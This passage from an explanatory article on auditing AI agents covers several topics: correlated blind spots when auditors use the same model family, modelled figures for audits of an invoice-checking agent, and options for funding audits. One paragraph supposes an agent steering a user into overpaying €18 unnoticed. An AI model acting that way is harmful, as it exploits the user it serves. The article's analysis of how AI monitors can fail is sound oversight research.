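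The formula describes how reliable an average is, not how likely every auditor is to miss the same fault. If each auditor misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.44, two auditors will both miss about 4.9%, compared with 1% if they were independent. For nine auditors, the correlation isn't enough to calculate the share they would all miss. It could be 4.6% if they share a flaw, but might be only 0.9% if some faults are harder to spot than others. A provider would need to test panels of at least three auditors to find out which figure is closer.

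### Figures from a model, not from audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate how many faults different audits would report for an imaginary agent that checks a company's invoices. They chose the inputs themselves and tested no real agents. In their model, an internal team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs reports 5.9% of the missed faults of two kinds and none of two other kinds.

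The 5.9% depends on the assumptions that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses come from weaknesses it shares with the agent and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Within the ranges Ghanem and Al-Bander consider, the result varies from 2.0% to 15.7%.

In the same model, which AI an auditor uses matters more than who employs the auditor. Of the faults each handles worst, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family reports 8.9%, while an internal team with unrelated AI and tamper-proof records reports 51.6%.

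That comparison assumes that an outside firm reports 90% of what it finds even when the company under audit pays it. Gujarat's auditors were also paid by the companies they audited, and they reported violations at about 35% of the rate that rechecks found. Many of them probably hadn't taken all the measurements, so the 35% isn't quite comparable to the 90%. But if AI auditors reported only 35% of what they found, the best audit a provider could buy in this model would report 30% of the hardest faults instead of 77%.

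### Who could pay for audits of agents

No trial appears to have compared ways of funding AI audits, so the case for each rests on incentives and on experience elsewhere.

| Who pays | Why the payer might want the truth | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It wants to fix faults before users find them | The auditor wants the next contract |
| Users | They bear most of the losses | Each hopes that others will pay, and they can't demand the provider's records |
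| Insurer | It pays claims when the agent fails | It ignores losses that the policy doesn't cover |
| Levy on providers | The body that spends it need not depend on any one provider | The industry may gain control of that body |
| State | It can demand records and punish violations | It may lack money, expertise or political will |

The easiest arrangement is for the developer to pay, and six AI companies have promised the White House they will do so. A developer could reduce the pressure on its auditor by agreeing to a fixed fee for several years and paying in advance, though it would still choose who got the next contract. New York's attorney general reached a deal with credit-rating agencies in 2008 that required payment up front, according to Duflo and colleagues.

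Users could afford audits if they shared the cost. Repeating 400 washing-machine purchases at €15 per repeat would cost €6,000, or 6 cents for each of a year's 100,000 buyers. A consumer organisation could collect the money from its members, though people who paid nothing would benefit just as much from a published result. Users would also need some way to judge the auditor. Advertisers pay for verification themselves and still find it hard to tell how many bots the verification firms miss.

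Ghanem and Al-Bander give an auditor appointed and paid by an insurer their highest grade for control. The insurer's incentive works well for the €59 warranty, because the user can see the charge and file a claim. It works badly for steering, because if the agent makes her overpay by €18 and she never notices, the insurer loses nothing and has no reason to look. An insurer might also keep what it learns to itself and charge the provider a higher premium.

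A levy comes closest to the system in Gujarat, although the researchers there raised the money for their study and did not tax the plants. A provider that handles a million purchases a month and pays one cent on each would contribute €120,000 a year, enough to repeat 8,000 purchases. An outside body would assign the auditors and have others recheck part of their work. Any providers on its board would need to be a minority, because a majority could work together to choose lenient auditors.

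The state could do all of this itself, and it has powers that no private auditor has. But Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because people thought government inspections were failing, and a government that buys AI from the companies it audits may be reluctant to publish damaging findings about them. The state could instead leave the testing to assigned auditors and use its powers to obtain the records they need and penalise the providers they catch.
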